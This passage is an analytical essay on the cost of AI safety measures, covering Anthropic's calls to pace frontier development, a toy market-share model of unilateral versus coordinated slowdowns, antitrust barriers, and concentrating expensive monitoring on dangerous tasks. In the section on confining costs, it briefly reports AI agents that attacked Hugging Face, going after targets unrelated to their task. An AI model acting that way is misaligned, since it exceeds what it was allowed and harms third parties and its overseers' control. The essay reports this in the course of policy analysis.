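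Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, that the company has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its hand in ways outsiders can't easily see. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know the sums involved and have some idea of what Anthropic would have done without the mission.

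Amodei also describes a way for safety measures to offset part of their cost. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. The practice helps Anthropic recruit until rivals copy it. Anthropic then loses that advantage and its net cost rises, but the practice prevents more harm because it has spread across the industry. Mowshowitz likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

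### The price of acting alone

Under Anthropic's February policy, the cost of a pause depends on how far ahead the company is. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a paper co-written by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes a model with the same feature. In the model, developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which matters only relative to their rivals' performance.

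A simpler contest with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion. If one has a performance score of p and the other of q, the first wins this share of the market:

p¹⁰ ÷ (p¹⁰ + q¹⁰)

The tenth power means customers strongly favor the better product even when its lead is small. One developer then moves a tenth of its effort from performance to safety, which lowers its score by 10%.

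| Developer's score before the move | Share before | Share after moving alone | Loss from moving alone | Loss if the rival does the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival's | 50% | 26% | $24 billion | None |
| 30% higher | 93% | 83% | $10 billion | None |
| 50% higher | 98% | 95% | $3 billion | None |
| Twice as high | 99.9% | 99.7% | $0.2 billion | None |

The measure and the work it involves are the same in every row, but on a cost curve its bar would have a different height for each developer and would have to be redrawn whenever a rival released a model. The loss also depends on how strongly customers react to small differences, which nobody has measured. If the calculation used p and q instead of their tenth powers, a developer level with its rival would lose only $2.6 billion.

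Anthropic would pause in the cases near the bottom of this table but has said that it won't in those near the top. Its models don't become less dangerous when a competitor catches up, so under this policy Anthropic drops the safeguard for a reason unrelated to how much it is needed.

If both developers agree to move effort to safety, as in the last column, they do better on safety and no worse in sales, but each is still tempted to let the other move alone. If an equal rival has already moved a tenth of its effort to safety, a developer that stays put takes 74% of the market and would lose $24 billion in sales by following. Axios calls the industry's position a classic prisoner's dilemma for this reason.

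Rivals can also change the width of the bar. Suppose a month's delay would prevent two incidents, but half the customers move to a rival's equally risky model. The delay then prevents only one incident. A government that protects one forest faces the same problem if the loggers move to another forest.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

In June, Anthropic publicly made much the same point in *When AI builds itself* (2026), which raised the possibility of a coordinated pause. The company argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, as Quartz (2026) reports. A credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped.

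More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. Senior executives were among them (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, but they don't ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, 2026). They write that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration (text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Some signatories know what a delay would cost their employers, so the letter is better evidence than an outsider's guess, although they also have an interest in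 others sharing that cost.

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own, but the later steps depend on other companies and governments. This order suits competing companies because admitting evaluators barely reduces performance, and the evaluators' reports would let each company see whether the others were keeping an agreement.

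He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that a coordinated slowdown would provide this time without any loss of commercial advantage. He also wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" progress would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". This implies that the first months of delay sacrifice little and later months sacrifice much more, so a cost curve that shows "a slowdown" as a single flat bar would be misleading. The safety gained from a month of delay also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

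Competition law adds a legal cost to safety measures that laboratories take together. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust action may deter laboratories from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when this would clearly help. After Anthropic's June essay, he warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the law might also prevent an agreed pause. An exemption could therefore lower the cost of a joint measure without changing the measure itself. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before acting on safety.

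Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for a slowdown is now winning the race and preparing a share sale. In the contest, if both developers slow down equally, one with a score 50% above its rival's keeps its 98% of the market, while the rival stays at 2% and loses time in which it might have caught up. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale days before the June essay.

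Anthropic's enthusiasm is therefore a poor guide to what a joint slowdown would cost the others. In September, Altman and Elon Musk also spoke in favour of slowing down. Their support is more surprising, especially as one critic had told Scientific American in June that Musk would never do so. Their companies have not yet shown that they would give up sales to slow down.

### Confining the cost to the dangerous tasks

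The argument that competition makes expensive safety impossible usually assumes that a developer must pay for it on everything its systems do. A developer could instead reserve costly precautions, such as heavily vetted models that several monitors watch, for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If a share f of the work costs m times as much as usual, the total bill rises by

f × (m − 1)

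Making 0.1% of the work 100 times as expensive adds 9.9% to the total cost. The increase depends as much on the share of work affected as on the multiplier, so applying the same precautions to 1% of the work would add 99%.

Some customers would pay for reliability. A company moving its main database has far more to lose than someone tidying a spreadsheet, and might hire a much more reliable and expensive AI agent. A developer could also design its processes so that few tasks are dangerous. Most firms already do something similar with money, by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and having everyone else send them requests.

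The saving depends on identifying the dangerous tasks beforehand. If the tasks identified account for 90% of the risk, even perfect precautions on them leave the other 10% in place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were going after targets unrelated to their task. A cybersecurity test is obviously dangerous, so precautions limited to such tasks might have caught this incident, but they would miss an agent that misbehaves during routine office work. Restricting what ordinary agents can access helps because nobody has to guess which of them will misbehave.

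A 10% share is not necessarily small, either. If the money came out of spending on performance, it would be the same 10% that cost a developer $24 billion in the first row of the contest table. Concentrating the cost makes a safeguard affordable to a developer that has some lead or has customers who value reliability, but a developer in a close race still faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

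Costs may also be concentrated in time. In *Safety tax functions*, the spending a project needs on safety can rise and fall as its capabilities grow. A problem that researchers solve once needs a burst of spending and little afterwards, but one that returns with each new model needs spending indefinitely. Coordination depends on how high the required spending peaks, how suddenly it reaches that peak, how long it stays there and where it settles.

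Suppose a project must spend 5% of its budget on safety for 22 months and 50% for the two months in which its systems pass through a dangerous stage. The average is under 9%, which many developers could afford, but a developer that can never spend more than 20% would still fall short in the two dangerous months. A lead of two or three months over its rivals would let a developer slow down during that stage, so the lead is most valuable if the developer hasn't already used it up.

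Cotton-Barratt (2024) also suggests, in *AI safety tax dynamics*, that automated research could change the world into which more powerful systems arrive, so speeding up the beneficial uses of AI ahead of the others may be especially valuable. If those uses include safety research, a developer might reach the peak with better tools and find it lower than it looks today. If AI speeds up capabilities first, the peak arrives sooner, and a two-month lead may shrink to a few weeks.
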